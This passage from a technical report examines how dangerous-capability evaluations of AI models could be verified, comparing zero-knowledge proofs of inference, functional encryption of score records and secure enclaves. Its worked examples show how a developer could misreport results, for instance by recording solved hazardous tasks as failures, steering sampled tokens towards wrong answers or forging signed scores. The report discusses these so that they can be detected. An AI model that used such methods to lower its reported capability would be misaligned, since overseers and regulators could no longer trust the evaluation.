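which takes only $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides agree with a probability of at most one in $p$, where $p$ is the large prime at which the numbers wrap around. This simple check would require the verifier to see the matrices. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, use the sum-check protocol, which makes a similar saving possible while the matrices stay behind commitments.

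The non-linear steps, which usually need lookup tables, involve fewer operations but also take substantial resources to prove. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the computation and memory that proofs need, and some loss of precision, to these steps and to the conversion of fractions to whole numbers. *NanoZK* uses tables of 65,536 entries. These tables changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01%, whereas a simple polynomial approximation more than doubled it.

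Memory also limits these proofs. On a machine with 64 GB, *NanoZK* could prove a full block (one of the repeated layers in a language model) only up to a width of 128 numbers, while GPT-2's blocks are 768 wide. The paper's figure for GPT-2's width, about 68 seconds per block on a graphics processor, is projected from measurements at smaller widths.

Longer texts also take more computation to prove. Early systems proved the model's pass for each token separately. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead waits until the text is complete and proves a single pass over it. In a standard language model, the calculation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so this pass gives the model's prediction at every position. The proof then shows that each token in the reply is the one the model would have chosen. For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, this took 0.40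 seconds per token, which *zkAgent* reports is 767 times faster than *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The prover still has to cover the computation for every token, and the attention step compares each token with all earlier ones. A text of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million such pairs, compared with half a million for 1,000 tokens.

### Reported speeds

If each of the 200 hazardous tasks takes 5,000 tokens, including the question and the model's working, the whole test takes one million tokens.

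Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch* describes a tool that turns ordinary model code into a provable circuit. For Llama-3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, Polyhedra reports that proving takes about 150 seconds per token on one processor core. At that speed, the one-million-token test would take about 4.8 years. A thousand cores could finish it in under two days if the work divided evenly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which reviews the numbers published by 12 August 2026, cautions that the paper behind this figure describes no experimental set-up and has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

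The Israeli start-up Attestable reports much higher speeds. In August 2026 it announced $20 million in funding and, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, claims a mathematical breakthrough. Its published test ran Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It reports 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens, the longest it supports. At that speed, the million tokens would take about five hours.

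The two figures differ by a factor of 8,000 but are not directly comparable. One is for a single processor core and the other for a graphics processor, which does vastly more arithmetic per second, and the models and text lengths also differ. It is also unclear what Attestable's figure includes. Anthropic compares it with the speeds of other provers, which suggests it is a proving speed. But noze points out that Attestable gives no total time for producing a proof and no memory requirement, does not name its proof system, and calls the results "alpha". Without knowing the proof system, outsiders cannot examine whether the proofs are sound.

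Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, gives more detail about FlashProve, the prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 with 24 processor cores. Before the first proof, the prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

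FlashProve handles texts of at most 1,024 tokens, so it could not prove the 5,000-token tasks. If all 200 tasks fitted into 1,024 tokens, producing the proofs would take about 31 minutes on top of the 39 minutes of preparation. At about 19 MB each, the proofs would total 3.8 GB. A recipient with an ordinary 24-thread processor would need 17 seconds to check each proof, or 57 minutes for all of them, which is longer than the 31 minutes needed to produce them on the graphics processor.

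Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds. This is better evidence of progress than the comparison between Polyhedra and Attestable because the model is the same, though different hardware could account for part of the gain.

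| System | Model and conditions | Reported speed | One million tokens at that speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B, one processor core | 150 s per token | 4.8 years | Polyhedra |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens | 1.6 years | Infobae |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 8 days | Gailly and colleagues |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512-token transcript | 0.40 s per token | 4.6 days | Wang and colleagues |
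| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100, 16,000-token text | 53 tokens per second | 5.2 hours | noze |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 and 24 processor cores, 1,024-token texts | 110 tokens per second | 2.5 hours | Help Net Security |

All these speeds come from the people who built the systems. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun FlashProve, because its code is public and Meta offers the weights for download. Attestable has not published its code.

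FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. That comparison covers only reading a prompt, which takes vLLM less time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead for generated text may be smaller. A company could hardly afford this for every customer's question, but a dangerous-capability test is tiny compared with its ordinary traffic. A few hours on one graphics processor would be a trivial expense for a developer that spent tens of millions of dollars on training. Even ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks would take only about two days at Attestable's apparent speed.

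Developers could reduce the computation further by proving only part of the test. The developer would commit to all 200 results, and the recipient would then choose at random which ones the developer must prove. If the developer had reported ten solved tasks as failures, lowering its score from 46 to 36, proofs for 60 random tasks would have about a 97% chance of exposing at least one false entry. The method is much weaker near the alarm level. A developer with a score of 40 needs to misreport only one task to reach 39, and 60 proofs would catch that only 30% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks inside the computation itself. This weakens soundness but cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model.

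Speed does not help if the verifier has a bug, like the one that Trail of Bits exploited in Google's checking program. Anthropic's team therefore proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and wrote two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the fast verifier has no formal guarantee of its own. The team also does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The prover has not been formally checked. A bug in it could not make a correct verifier accept a false result, but it could leak information about the weights. The time it takes to generate a proof could also leak such information, and this version of FlashProve does not protect against that.

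### The proved model and the served model

Companies usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. The order of additions therefore affects the result. With three digits, $1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004$ comes to 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, because each small number is lost in the rounding. It comes to 1.01 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors can change the order depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same model does not always give the same answer to the same question.

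A proof in whole-number arithmetic has to fix one exact calculation. FlashProve proves an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights, so each stored weight has only 16 possible values before scaling. The integer version may perform about as well as the original on average and still write different text. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the text that follows. If two versions agree on 99.9% of tokens, the chance that they agree on all 5,000 tokens of a task is $0.999^{5000}$, or less than 1%.

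*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, none of the 192 replies the model generated in ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer version's top choice at every position. An honest company would therefore fail nearly every challenge under the "predict, then prove" scheme unless it served customers the integer version.

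In the 200-task test, a proved score of 36 would apply only to the integer version, and the version that customers use might solve 41, which is above the alarm level. A recipient who cares about the deployed model should ask that the integer version be deployed or that someone independent compare the two.

Sampling causes a separate problem. A fixed seed would let a circuit reproduce a model's random choices, but FlashProve requires the model to always choose its most likely token. Repeated attempts at a task would then produce the same reply, so an evaluator could not use them to find out whether the model sometimes succeeds. Anthropic also describes a looser check that accepts some other tokens, but Ticong notes that this gives less assurance. In a hazardous-capability test, a developer could use this freedom to pick acceptable tokens that steer the model towards a wrong answer. Two acceptable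 tokens at each of 20 positions would allow about a million possible replies.

### Which evaluations fit a proof

Multiple-choice tests suit these proofs best. If the model answers with a single letter and each question has 500 tokens, FlashProve would take about 15 minutes to produce 200 proofs, plus preparation time. The proof can cover the model's answers, their comparison with a committed answer key and the final count. It cannot show that the key is correct or that the prompts brought out the model's full ability. Many current models also reason at length before answering, and the proof must then cover all of that reasoning.

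Grading free-text answers often requires a second language model. This grader reads everything the first model wrote, so proving its work too at least roughly doubles the number of tokens the proofs must cover. If another company owns the grader, the two companies can prove their parts separately. The developer proves that its model produced the answer behind a published commitment, and the other company proves that its grader returned "pass" or "fail" for that answer. But the grader's owner has to read the answers, including the dangerous ones.

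Even a complete proof would establish only that the grader gave 36 passes. Suppose the model solved 36 tasks, and the grader judges 5% of all answers wrongly. On average, it would fail about two of the correct answers and pass about eight of the 164 incorrect ones, for a total of 42 passes. The developer would have a valid proof of a score above the alarm level, although the true score was below it. The evaluator has to measure the grader's error rate separately from the proof, by comparing its grades with human judgements.

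Tests of agents, which are models that use software and act over many steps, depend on events outside the model. In a computer-intrusion task, the model issues a command, receives the target machine's output and generates its next command. Wang and colleagues built zkAgent for agents. It proves the model's part of the transcript and attaches a separate proof to each tool result. If the tool is a program that can run again on the same input, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, the kind of software Google used for its quantum claim, can prove its output. If the result came from a website, a technique called zkTLS can prove that a particular server sent it over an encrypted connection. For one real run of a coding assistant, the complete proof took 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

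That is fast enough for an evaluation, but a realistic intrusion test is harder to cover than a coding assistant's tool calls. The target may be a simulated network of several machines, each executing billions of instructions per second, and proving all of that would be far more work than proving the model. The evaluator would more likely run the network itself and sign a log of what the machines returned. The proof could then show that the model's commands followed from the signed log. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator that the network worked properly and was as hard to break into as claimed. zkTLS has a similar limit, since it shows what a server sent but not whether the information was true.

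Human experts have to grade some answers. Each expert can sign a grade together with a commitment to the transcript. The developer can then prove that two approved experts graded every transcript, that a third decided wherever they disagreed, and that the final grades add up to 36. It could also prove how often the experts agreed without revealing any individual grade. These proofs don't show that the experts read the transcripts carefully or judged them correctly, and the experts still have to see the hazardous material in readable form.

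Trials of how much a model helps novices are the least suited to these proofs. Researchers randomly assign people without expertise to a group that may use the model or a group that may use only other sources, then compare how many in each group complete a task, such as a laboratory procedure. A proof could show that the replies came from the committed model, if participants used a version the proof system can handle. It could also show that the researchers assigned people to groups using a random number fixed in advance, and that they correctly calculated the difference between the groups from committed data. But the data come from people and laboratories, so no proof can show that the participants were novices, that those in the second group did not secretly use a chatbot at home, or that a flask held the recorded substance. The people who ran or observed the trial have to vouch for these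 things.

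## Functional encryption of evaluation records

After grading, the record of the 200-task test is a list of 200 zeros and ones. A zero-knowledge proof can establish one fact about that list, and a recipient with a new question needs a new proof from the prover. With functional encryption, the evaluator can instead publish the whole list encrypted, and recipients get keys that each reveal the result of one calculation on it. A regulator's key might reveal only the total, 36.

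Functional encryption can reveal totals and weighted totals with little computation, using well-studied cryptography. Revealing only whether a total reached a threshold, such as 40, is harder, and running a large language model under functional encryption is far from feasible.

### Four algorithms and a guarantee

Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, set out the formal definition in 2011. A scheme has four algorithms:

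1. Set-up creates a public key $pk$ and a master key $mk$.
2. Key generation takes the master key and a function $f$ and produces a key $sk_f$ for that function.
3. Encryption takes the public key and some data $x$ and produces a ciphertext. Anyone can do this.
4. Decryption takes $sk_f$ and the ciphertext and returns $f(x)$.

In symbols, $\text{Dec}(sk_f, \text{Enc}(pk, x)) = f(x)$. Ordinary public-key encryption is the special case in which the only function returns $x$ itself. Anyone who sees the ciphertext can also learn the length of the data, and so in this case that the test had 200 tasks.

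Someone who holds keys for several functions should learn only the results of those functions. Boneh and colleagues define this requirement precisely with a game. An attacker collects keys and chooses two records that give the same result under every key it holds. A challenger encrypts one of the records, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. For example, an attacker with a key for the total number of solved tasks could choose one list in which the model solved tasks 1 to 36 and another in which it solved tasks 165 to 200. Both totals are 36, so the ciphertext must not help the attacker tell the lists apart.

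Fully homomorphic encryption also allows any calculation on encrypted data, but the result stays encrypted. A regulator could add up the 200 encrypted entries but could not read the result, an encryption of 36. The owner of the secret key would have to decrypt it, and the same key decrypts all 200 entries. *Functional Encryption*, a survey by Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2012), illustrates the difference with a spam filter. Under homomorphic encryption, a mail server can attach an encrypted verdict to each encrypted message, but it cannot block spam because it cannot read the verdict. With a functional key, the server learns whether each message is spam and nothing else about it.

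In multi-party computation, the parties exchange messages while the calculation runs. *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption* (Hong, Kim and colleagues) points out that the data owner then has to take part throughout, whereas with homomorphic encryption the owner only has to help decrypt the result. With functional encryption, the owner can leave after encrypting the data, as long as someone else can issue keys. A regulator could then ask a new question years later, even if the evaluator had closed.

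### Computing the total of 36

Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues, in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products*, gave a practical scheme in 2015 for one family of functions. An inner product multiplies each entry of a list by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\langle y, z \rangle = y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 + \dots + y_{200} z_{200}.$$

If all the weights are 1, the inner product is the number of solved tasks.

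The scheme uses a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, in which every element is a power of one element $g$. Computing $g^a$ from $a$ is easy, but finding a large random $a$ from $g^a$ is infeasible. This reverse problem is the discrete logarithm. At set-up, the issuer of the keys picks 200 secret random numbers $s_1, \dots, s_{200}$ as the master key and publishes $h_i = g^{s_i}$ for each task. To encrypt the results $z_1, \dots, z_{200}$, the evaluator picks a random number $r$ and publishes

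$$c_0 = g^r, \qquad c_i = h_i^{\,r} \, g^{z_i}.$$

The key for the weights $y$ is a single number, $k_y = \sum y_i s_i$. Its holder computes

$$\frac{\prod c_i^{\,y_i}}{c_0^{\,k_y}} = \frac{g^{\,r\sum y_i s_i \,+\, \sum y_i z_i}}{g^{\,r \sum y_i s_i}} = g^{\sum y_i z_i}.$$

The factor $h_i^r$ hides each entry. The key lets its holder cancel these factors in the weighted product, but not individually. With the all-ones key, the result is $g^{36}$. There are only 201 possible totals, so the recipient compares this value with $g^0, g^1, \dots, g^{200}$ and finds that the total is 36.

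The arithmetic can be checked by hand in a small example that uses whole numbers that wrap around at 23, $g = 2$, and three tasks with the results 1, 0 and 1. If the secrets are 3, 5 and 7, the public values are 8, 9 and 13. With $r = 4$, the ciphertext is $c_0 = 16$ followed by 4, 6 and 13. The key for the total is $3 + 5 + 7 = 15$. The product $4 \times 6 \times 13$ comes to 13, and $16^{15}$ comes to 9. Dividing 13 by 9 gives 4, because $9 \times 4 = 36$, which wraps around to 13. Since $4 = 2^2$, the model solved two tasks.

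A key with hazard weights works the same way. Suppose the evaluator gives each task a weight of 1, 2 or 5, and the 36 solved tasks are 20 with weight 1, 10 with weight 2 and 6 with weight 5. The key returns $20 + 20 + 30 = 70$. The recipient needs the weights to decrypt, so it learns which task numbers the evaluator considers most dangerous, but not what the tasks are.

The ciphertext has 201 group elements, about 6.4 KB on a common elliptic curve. Encrypting it takes a few hundred exponentiations, and finding the total takes about 200 multiplications, one exponentiation and a short search. Either step should take well under a second on a laptop. The search is practical only when the result is small, as it is for a count.

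Abdalla and colleagues also give a version based on learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations. This version avoids the search, and nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on learning with errors. Quantum attacks matter for published records because anyone can keep a ciphertext for decades, and the elliptic-curve version would be open to the kind of attack that Google studied.

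The security proof for the version above relies on the standard assumption that someone who sees $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$ cannot tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element. If all the attacker's keys give the same results for two lists $z$ and $z'$, they also give those results for any mixture $uz + (1-u)z'$. A random mixture does not show which list the challenger chose, and an attacker who could tell an encryption of the chosen list from an encryption of such a mixture could also break the assumption. The proof covers only attackers who name their two lists before seeing the public key. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé later removed that restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*.

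### What several keys reveal together

Suppose a recipient has a key for the total and gets a second key for the total without task 17, perhaps because the parties dispute that task. The first key returns 36 and the second returns 35, so the recipient learns that the model solved task 17.

The recipient can also subtract the keys themselves. The first key is the sum of all 200 secrets and the second is the same sum without $s_{17}$, so the difference is $s_{17}$. That number decrypts the result for task 17 in every record encrypted with the same public key, including records of models that do not exist yet. Two recipients with one key each can do the same if they cooperate.

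A recipient who holds 200 linearly independent keys, meaning that no key's weight list is a linear combination of the others, has 200 equations for 200 unknowns and can work out the whole encrypted list. Abdalla and colleagues stress that this is inherent in the function. No scheme could prevent it, because the permitted results determine the list.

Far fewer keys can be enough when every entry is 0 or 1. Suppose a key gives the first 20 tasks the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288, and all other tasks the weight 0. Every combination of solved tasks has a different weighted score. The highest possible score is 1,048,575, which is small enough for the search, so one key reveals 20 results and ten such keys reveal all 200. Even ordinary-looking hazard weights can reveal the result of a single task. If task 17 is the only one with an odd weight, the weighted score is odd exactly when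 the model solved it.

The issuer therefore has to consider each new key together with all earlier ones, whoever holds them. Dupont and Pointcheval (2017), in *Functional Encryption with Oblivious Helper*, propose an additional safeguard. For each query, a recipient needs both its key and the cooperation of an online helper, which limits the number of queries. The helper may learn which ciphertext the query concerns, but it learns neither the function nor the answer. If it colludes with a recipient, the recipient can learn everything its keys allow, as in ordinary functional encryption. The drawback is that recipients again depend on someone being online.

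### Why "is the total at least 40?" is harder

Inner-product schemes compute weighted sums of entries, and quadratic schemes can also multiply entries in pairs. For example, if two graders mark every task independently, a quadratic key could reveal how many tasks both of them passed without revealing either grader's marks.

The threshold question needs a function that returns 0 for totals from 0 to 39 and 1 for totals from 40 to 200. A polynomial in the total that did this would take the value 1 at 161 points. A non-constant polynomial can take the same value at most as many times as its degree, so its degree would have to be at least 161. This rules out inner products, which have degree 1, and quadratic functions, which have degree 2. Formulas that treat the tasks differently do not help, because averaging such a formula over all orders of the tasks gives a polynomial in the total of no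 higher degree.

These schemes cannot repeat a quadratic step, which would soon reach a high enough degree. They use pairings, operations on elliptic curves that can multiply two hidden numbers. Boneh and colleagues explain that the product ends up in a different group, where the operation cannot be repeated. Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues (2019) faced the same limit in *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, when they used a quadratic scheme to classify encrypted images. Choosing the highest score is also a comparison, so their program decrypts the scores before comparing them. In the 200-task test, the recipient would see the total of 36 and compare it with 40 itself, although a threshold certificate is supposed to hide that total.

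An evaluator that has already added up the results can avoid the problem by encrypting the total $t$ in a special form. Boneh and colleagues describe schemes that reveal only whether an inner product is zero. The evaluator encrypts the list $1, t, t^2, \dots, t^{40}$, and the key contains the coefficients of the polynomial

$$x(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-39).$$

The inner product of the two lists is the polynomial's value at $t$, which is zero exactly when the total lies between 0 and 39. The regulator learns that the model stayed below the alarm level, but the ciphertext no longer contains the individual results, so the regulator cannot use it to answer later questions about them.

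The helper in Dupont and Pointcheval's scheme offers another way to answer the question while keeping the full list. A recipient can ask whether an inner product lies in a chosen interval, such as 40 to 200, and learns only yes or no. The helper learns the interval's size but not its position. It must still limit the number of questions, because eight well-chosen ones are enough to find any total between 0 and 200.

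### Schemes for any function

Other schemes work for any function a computer can evaluate, so they can be used to answer the threshold question directly. If the recipient has only one key, a garbled circuit is enough. The encryptor builds the record into a general-purpose program that takes the description of a function as input, then scrambles the program. A recipient can run the scrambled program once, using a secret label for every bit of the input. Each bit has two labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and the recipient's key opens only those that spell out its approved function. A recipient with two different keys would have both labels for some bits, and the security guarantee would fail.

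More elaborate schemes allow several keys under standard assumptions, but the parties have to fix the maximum number in advance, and the ciphertext grows with that number. A regulator and four foreign governments could agree on five keys at the outset, but the security proof would no longer apply if a sixth were issued.

The known general constructions that support an unlimited number of keys use indistinguishability obfuscation or similarly powerful tools. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works, but nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Ryffel and colleagues noted in 2019 that attacks had broken concrete versions. Later constructions rest on better-studied assumptions but are still far from practical. Hong and colleagues call functional encryption built from such tools "only theoretically feasible".

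A key for the whole evaluation would have to cover running the model on all 200 tasks, grading the answers and adding up the grades. The inputs would also come from two parties, since the developer has the weights and the evaluator has the tasks. Practical experiments have been far smaller. Ryffel and colleagues classified encrypted images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, in under three seconds and with over 97.7% accuracy. A general quadratic function of 784 inputs would have needed over 1.2 million pairings, so they limited the encrypted part to 40 hidden units, which needed only 80 pairings, and ran the remaining layers on decrypted data.

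*Privacy-preserving Credit Scoring via Functional Encryption* (Andolfo, Coppolino and colleagues, 2021) used a similar network to estimate whether borrowers would repay their loans. With 20 attributes and 200 borrowers in the system, computing the score took 17.3 seconds. The paper notes that several machines could share the work.

Decrypting a network's intermediate values can expose the input. Hong and colleagues cite an attack that partly recovered the original data from such values. Their protocol keeps them encrypted by making each layer's output a new ciphertext. They demonstrated it on a two-layer network with two small datasets, one on irises and one on breast cancer, and describe its running time as a significant drawback. A large language model has dozens of layers and repeats its calculation for every token, so these results give no reason to expect a practical version soon.

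### A stronger guarantee and its limits

Some insecure schemes pass the guessing game. Boneh and colleagues give an example in which the only permitted function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and never gives two inputs the same output. A scheme that published the data unencrypted would still pass, because the attacker has to name two different records with the same result, and there are none. Passing the game is therefore not enough when a function's output is supposed to hide its input only because the function is hard to reverse, as with a hash of the transcripts. A total hides the individual results more simply, because a huge number of different lists add up to 36.

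Under a stricter definition, a scheme is secure if a simulator that receives only the results the keys would give, and never sees the ciphertext, can reproduce everything an attacker learns. This would show that the ciphertext reveals nothing beyond those results. Boneh and colleagues proved that no scheme can fully meet this definition, even for the simple function of opening messages addressed to a particular person.

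The proof is a counting argument. When recipients can request keys after the ciphertext is public, the simulator must produce a fake ciphertext before it receives the message, and later a key that opens the ciphertext correctly. Suppose a key has 256 bits and the message consists of 384 random bits. The fake ciphertext can open to at most $2^{256}$ different messages, one for each possible key, but there are $2^{384}$ possible messages, so the simulator will almost certainly fail.

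Some schemes do meet the definition if the proof treats a hash function as perfectly random and lets the simulator choose its outputs. Real hash functions are fixed, so such a proof is good evidence of security but not a full guarantee. *On the semantic security of functional encryption schemes* (Barbosa and Farshim, 2013) identifies several shortcomings in the 2011 definitions and proposes alternative definitions, which led to further possibility and impossibility results.

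The impossibility proof would apply to an evaluator that publishes a record and issues keys afterwards. Such an evaluator has to rely on the guessing-game definition of security or on a proof that assumes an idealised hash function, although the impossibility proof does not provide a way to read the record. For a total or a weighted total, the guessing-game definition seems adequate.

### Who vouches for the record

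Functional encryption hides the list of results but does not show that the list is true. If a developer grades its own test and records ten of 46 solved tasks as failures, decrypting with the key for the total gives 36, the correct sum of the recorded entries. The entries also do not have to be zeros and ones, so the developer could record all 46 successes and enter −10 for one failed task. Someone who has only the key for the total would again see 36.

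A dishonest issuer could also hand out a faulty key. If the evaluator both encrypts the list and issues the keys, it knows the random number $r$ and can work out a false key that turns 36 into 26. The recipient can detect this in the inner-product scheme by checking that

$$g^{k_y} = \prod h_i^{\,y_i},$$

since everything on the right is public or part of the agreed weights.

Other schemes need additional mechanisms for such checks. Koutsos and Papadopoulos review two earlier approaches in *Publicly Auditable Functional Encryption*. With *verifiable* functional encryption, the recipient can check that all its results could have come from a single record, even if the encryptor and the issuer conspire. *Consistent* functional encryption also covers cases in which only one of the two is dishonest. If the encryptor is honest, the recipient can be sure that the results come from the record the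 encryptor used.

Both approaches protect someone who has a key. If a regulator decrypts the total and announces 36, the public has no key to check it with. The regulator could publish its key, but then anyone could also find the total of every other record encrypted with the same public key. Koutsos and Papadopoulos introduce *publicly auditable* functional encryption, in which the issuer publishes a commitment to each secret key. The regulator then proves that the committed key gives 36 for the published ciphertext, and anyone can verify the proof without being able to decrypt anything.

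The construction has separate versions for different combinations of dishonest parties. If the issuer may conspire with the regulator, the construction uses four copies of the underlying scheme. If the encryptor may also conspire with them, the privacy guarantee holds only when the encryptor fixes all its records before the issuer hands out any keys. A single finished test meets that condition, but a yearly series of tests with the same keys would not.

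None of these methods can detect that the developer recorded ten successes as failures. When the encryptor may be dishonest, Koutsos and Papadopoulos's scheme can guarantee only that some valid record gives the announced result, and the false list is such a record. A short zero-knowledge proof could show that every entry is 0 or 1, but the developer would need a proof of the whole evaluation to show that the entries are the real results. Otherwise, an evaluator that recipients trust has to grade the answers, encrypt the list and sign the ciphertext.

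### Who holds the master key

Whoever holds the master key can create a key for any permitted function, including one that reads the result of a single task, and so can read the whole list of results. An evaluator that graded the tasks already knows the results, so it learns nothing new by holding the master key. But it could later refuse to issue keys, or issue one that reveals more than the developer agreed to. If the developer holds the master key, it can see which tasks its model solved, and the evaluator may want to hide that.

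Andolfo and colleagues faced a similar choice. Their credit-scoring company used secure enclaves, which required customers to trust the chip maker Intel. Functional encryption would remove the need to trust Intel, but it would require a trusted authority to generate the keys.

In the inner-product scheme, two parties can share this power. The developer picks secrets $a_i$, the evaluator picks secrets $b_i$, and each master secret is $s_i = a_i + b_i$. They compute the public values by multiplying $g^{a_i}$ by $g^{b_i}$, so neither has to reveal its secrets. When both approve a list of weights, each gives the recipient its part of the key, and the recipient adds them:

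$$k_y = \sum y_i a_i + \sum y_i b_i.$$

Neither party can issue a key alone, so the regulator needs the consent of both to get the result for task 17. Either party can also block a legitimate request, so a regulator may want the keys it is entitled to before the test begins. The two parties can issue them in advance because a key depends on the weights and the master secrets, not on the results.

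### One ciphertext for several recipients

Functional encryption is most useful when several recipients are entitled to different facts about the same test. Suppose the 200 tasks comprise 80 on chemistry, 60 on biology and 60 on computer intrusion, and the model solves 12, 9 and 15 of them. The evaluator publishes one ciphertext, and the issuer hands out these keys:

| Recipient | Weights in the key | Result |
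|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 for every task | 36 |
| Chemical weapons agency | 1 for chemistry tasks, 0 for the rest | 12 |
| Cybersecurity agency | 1 for intrusion tasks, 0 for the rest | 15 |
| National regulator | Hazard weights of 1, 2 or 5 | 70 |

Given the public values, a ciphertext in this scheme fits only one list of results, so the evaluator cannot tell the chemical weapons agency that the model solved 12 chemistry tasks and use a different list for the public total. If the regulator later wants different hazard weights, it needs a new key but no new ciphertext. The agencies could also combine their results and subtract 12 and 15 from the public total to learn that the model solved 9 biology tasks.

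If the parties can list all the questions before the evaluator publishes the record, they hardly need functional encryption. Boneh and colleagues describe a "brute force" scheme that uses a separate pair of ordinary encryption keys for each question. The evaluator computes each answer and encrypts it separately, so the ciphertext might contain "36" for one recipient, "70" for another and "below 40" for a third. The threshold question is then no harder than any other. But the evaluator could give inconsistent answers, and any later question would require a new ciphertext.

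The experiments with images, loans and medical data used functional encryption to run small models on private inputs. Publishing an evaluation record requires a much simpler calculation. But if only a few recipients need an answer and the evaluator is still available, the evaluator can send each of them a digitally signed number instead of using functional encryption.

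## Evaluations inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that neither the developer nor the evaluator can look into. It offers a practical way to run the 200-task test without either party showing its secrets to the other, which functional encryption and zero-knowledge proofs do not. The developer sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted tasks. The model attempts the tasks there, a grading program counts 36 solved tasks, and the enclave releases that number with a signature and shuts down.

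Inside the enclave, the data is readable and the processor works as usual, so the model doesn't have to be converted to integer arithmetic. It can sample tokens at random and write long answers, and a second model can grade them in the same enclave. However, the recipient has to trust the company that made the chip.

### What the chip signs

Enclaves are meant for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they do not fully trust. Trask and colleagues (2026) note that such a company could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

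An operator who copies an enclave's memory or removes the disk should get only scrambled data, because the enclave's data is encrypted in both places. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory, but newer kinds, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a graphics processor.

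To deal with false programs, the chip measures the software, which means that it hashes each layer before that layer starts. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. A common method folds every new layer $L_{j+1}$ into the previous measurement:

$$m_{j+1} = H\big(m_j \,\|\, H(L_{j+1})\big).$$

A change in any layer changes the final measurement $m$. The chip then signs an attestation:

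$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\, pk,\, n).$$

Here $pk$ is a public key that the enclave has just created, and $n$ is a random number chosen by whoever asks for the attestation. The random number shows that the signature is new, since nobody could have prepared it in advance. The evaluator encrypts its tasks with $pk$, so only the enclave that produced the attestation can read them. This prevents an impostor from passing on another machine's genuine attestation and collecting the data itself.

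The measurement is only a string of characters, so the evaluator still has to know which software it stands for. This requires a *reproducible build*, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. The evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person can expose the swap by compiling the public code and publishing the mismatch.

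Software can be unsafe even when its measurement is correct. If the measured operating system allows remote logins, an administrator can log in after the attestation and change the program. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and their programs can send out only what the parties agreed to. Somebody has to examine the entire *trusted computing base*, which is all the software in which a flaw could break the guarantees.

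### Trust in the chip maker

The lowest layers cannot be examined in this way. The code inside the processor that manages the enclave is closed-source, and the company that wrote it also vouches for the chip's signing key. Trask and colleagues argue that users have to trust this company only to a limited extent. The code is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one of them, and the attestation includes the code's version, so users can refuse old versions. They conclude that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break the guarantees, and that users who think this is unlikely can be very confident in the guarantees.

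An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can forge an evaluation result without accomplices. Suppose a model solved 36 of 200 tasks and its developer wanted to report 26. To forge a zero-knowledge proof of the lower score, the developer would have to break the underlying mathematics or find a bug. With a stolen signing key, it could sign "26 of 200" without running the model, and the certificate would look genuine.

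The guarantee also weakens when one company has several roles. Amazon designs the Nitro enclaves and operates the data centres that house them, so customers must trust a single company instead of relying on two not to conspire. The same problem arises when the model's developer owns the cloud.

### Attestable Audits

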